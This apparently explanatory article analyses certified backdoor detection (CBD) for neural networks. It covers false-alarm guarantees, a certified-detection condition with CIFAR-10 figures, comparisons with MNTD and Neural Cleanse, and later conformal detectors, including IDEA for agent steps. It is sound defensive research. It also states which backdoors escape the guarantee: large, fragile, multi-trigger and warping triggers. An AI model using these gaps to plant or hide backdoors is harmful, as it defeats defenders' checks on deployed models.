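The three detectors with labelled thresholds can be compared fairly well, since each uses the threshold that catches the most backdoors with 5% false alarms. MNTD came last even though it also trains on labelled models, so the extra labels didn't give it an advantage here. But all three have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% on every dataset, which suggests that the researchers chose the thresholds on the same networks they used for testing, an advantage Neural Cleanse did not have.

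With m at 20% of the total, CBD caught about as many backdoors with 10 shadow models as with 100, except for patches on SVHN, where detection fell from 95% to 75%. This comparison is close to a plot of performance against M, though for clean models only.

### What the guarantee covers

CBD has a guaranteed limit on its expected false alarm rate and a condition under which it is certain to detect a backdoor. With 100 shadow models, the limit is 6/101, or about 6%, when m = 0, and 25/101, or about 25%, when m = 20. The researchers observed a rate of about 25% on CIFAR-10 with m = 20. In the marketplace example, that could mean about 245 false alarms among the 990 clean networks. CBD has its best detection rate with m = 20, but its guarantee on false alarms is rather weak at that setting.

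These rates are averages over possible sets of shadow models, and the rate for a single set varies more when the set is small. If the limit is reached, the rate for a single set typically differs from the average by about 4 percentage points with 100 shadow models and about 13 points with 10.

The limit also assumes that clean suspect models tend to score lower than the shadow models. Xiang and colleagues found this on all four datasets they checked, and they expect it to hold generally because real networks are trained on more data than shadow models. If the assumption holds, a mismatch between shadow and suspect models makes CBD miss backdoors instead of raising false alarms. MNTD had the opposite problem in tests by Qiu and colleagues, where the suspect models scored far above the shadow models. A clean model trained on very little data could still break CBD's assumption.

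The condition for certain detection is

d < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

Here d is the size of the trigger's change to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The noise has standard deviation σ, and s is the score threshold. Each image has some share of noisy triggered copies that the model still classifies as the target class, and π is the smallest such share across the images used. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

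With the CIFAR-10 noise level of 1.14 and a threshold of 0.5, CBD is certain to catch a trigger that works on 90% of noisy copies if d is below 1.46. If the trigger works on 99%, the limit rises to 2.65. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white 3×3 patch on a black background has a d of √27, or about 5.2, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. On traffic signs, CBD with m = 20 caught 90% of patch backdoors but could guarantee detection of only 15%.

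A defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't check whether a backdoor meets the condition. If CBD raises no alarm, they can rule out backdoors that meet it, but not larger or more fragile ones. The guarantee also excludes backdoors with several triggers or targets. CBD can't detect warping triggers, although Xiang and colleagues point out that adding a little noise to incoming images stops many of these from working.

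Later conformal methods have moved towards judging single inputs. *RPP* (2026) looks for poisoned training images and limits the false-alarm rate to α + 1/(n + 1), where α is the chosen rate and n is the number of clean calibration images. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) applies the approach to image-caption pairs, and *IDEA* to the steps of a software agent. *IDEA* also uses the same threshold rule, with clean calibration data, for many of the detectors it is compared with. Comparisons of model detectors often lack this kind of equal treatment.

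Calibration takes much less compute for these methods because each example is an image or a step, whereas CBD has to train a whole network for each example. Under the rule in *IDEA*, a detector aiming for 1% false alarms needs at least 99 clean examples. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the detector never raises an alarm. A detector of backdoored networks would therefore need at least 99 clean networks trained for each task, and in the marketplace example about half of its alarms would still be false.
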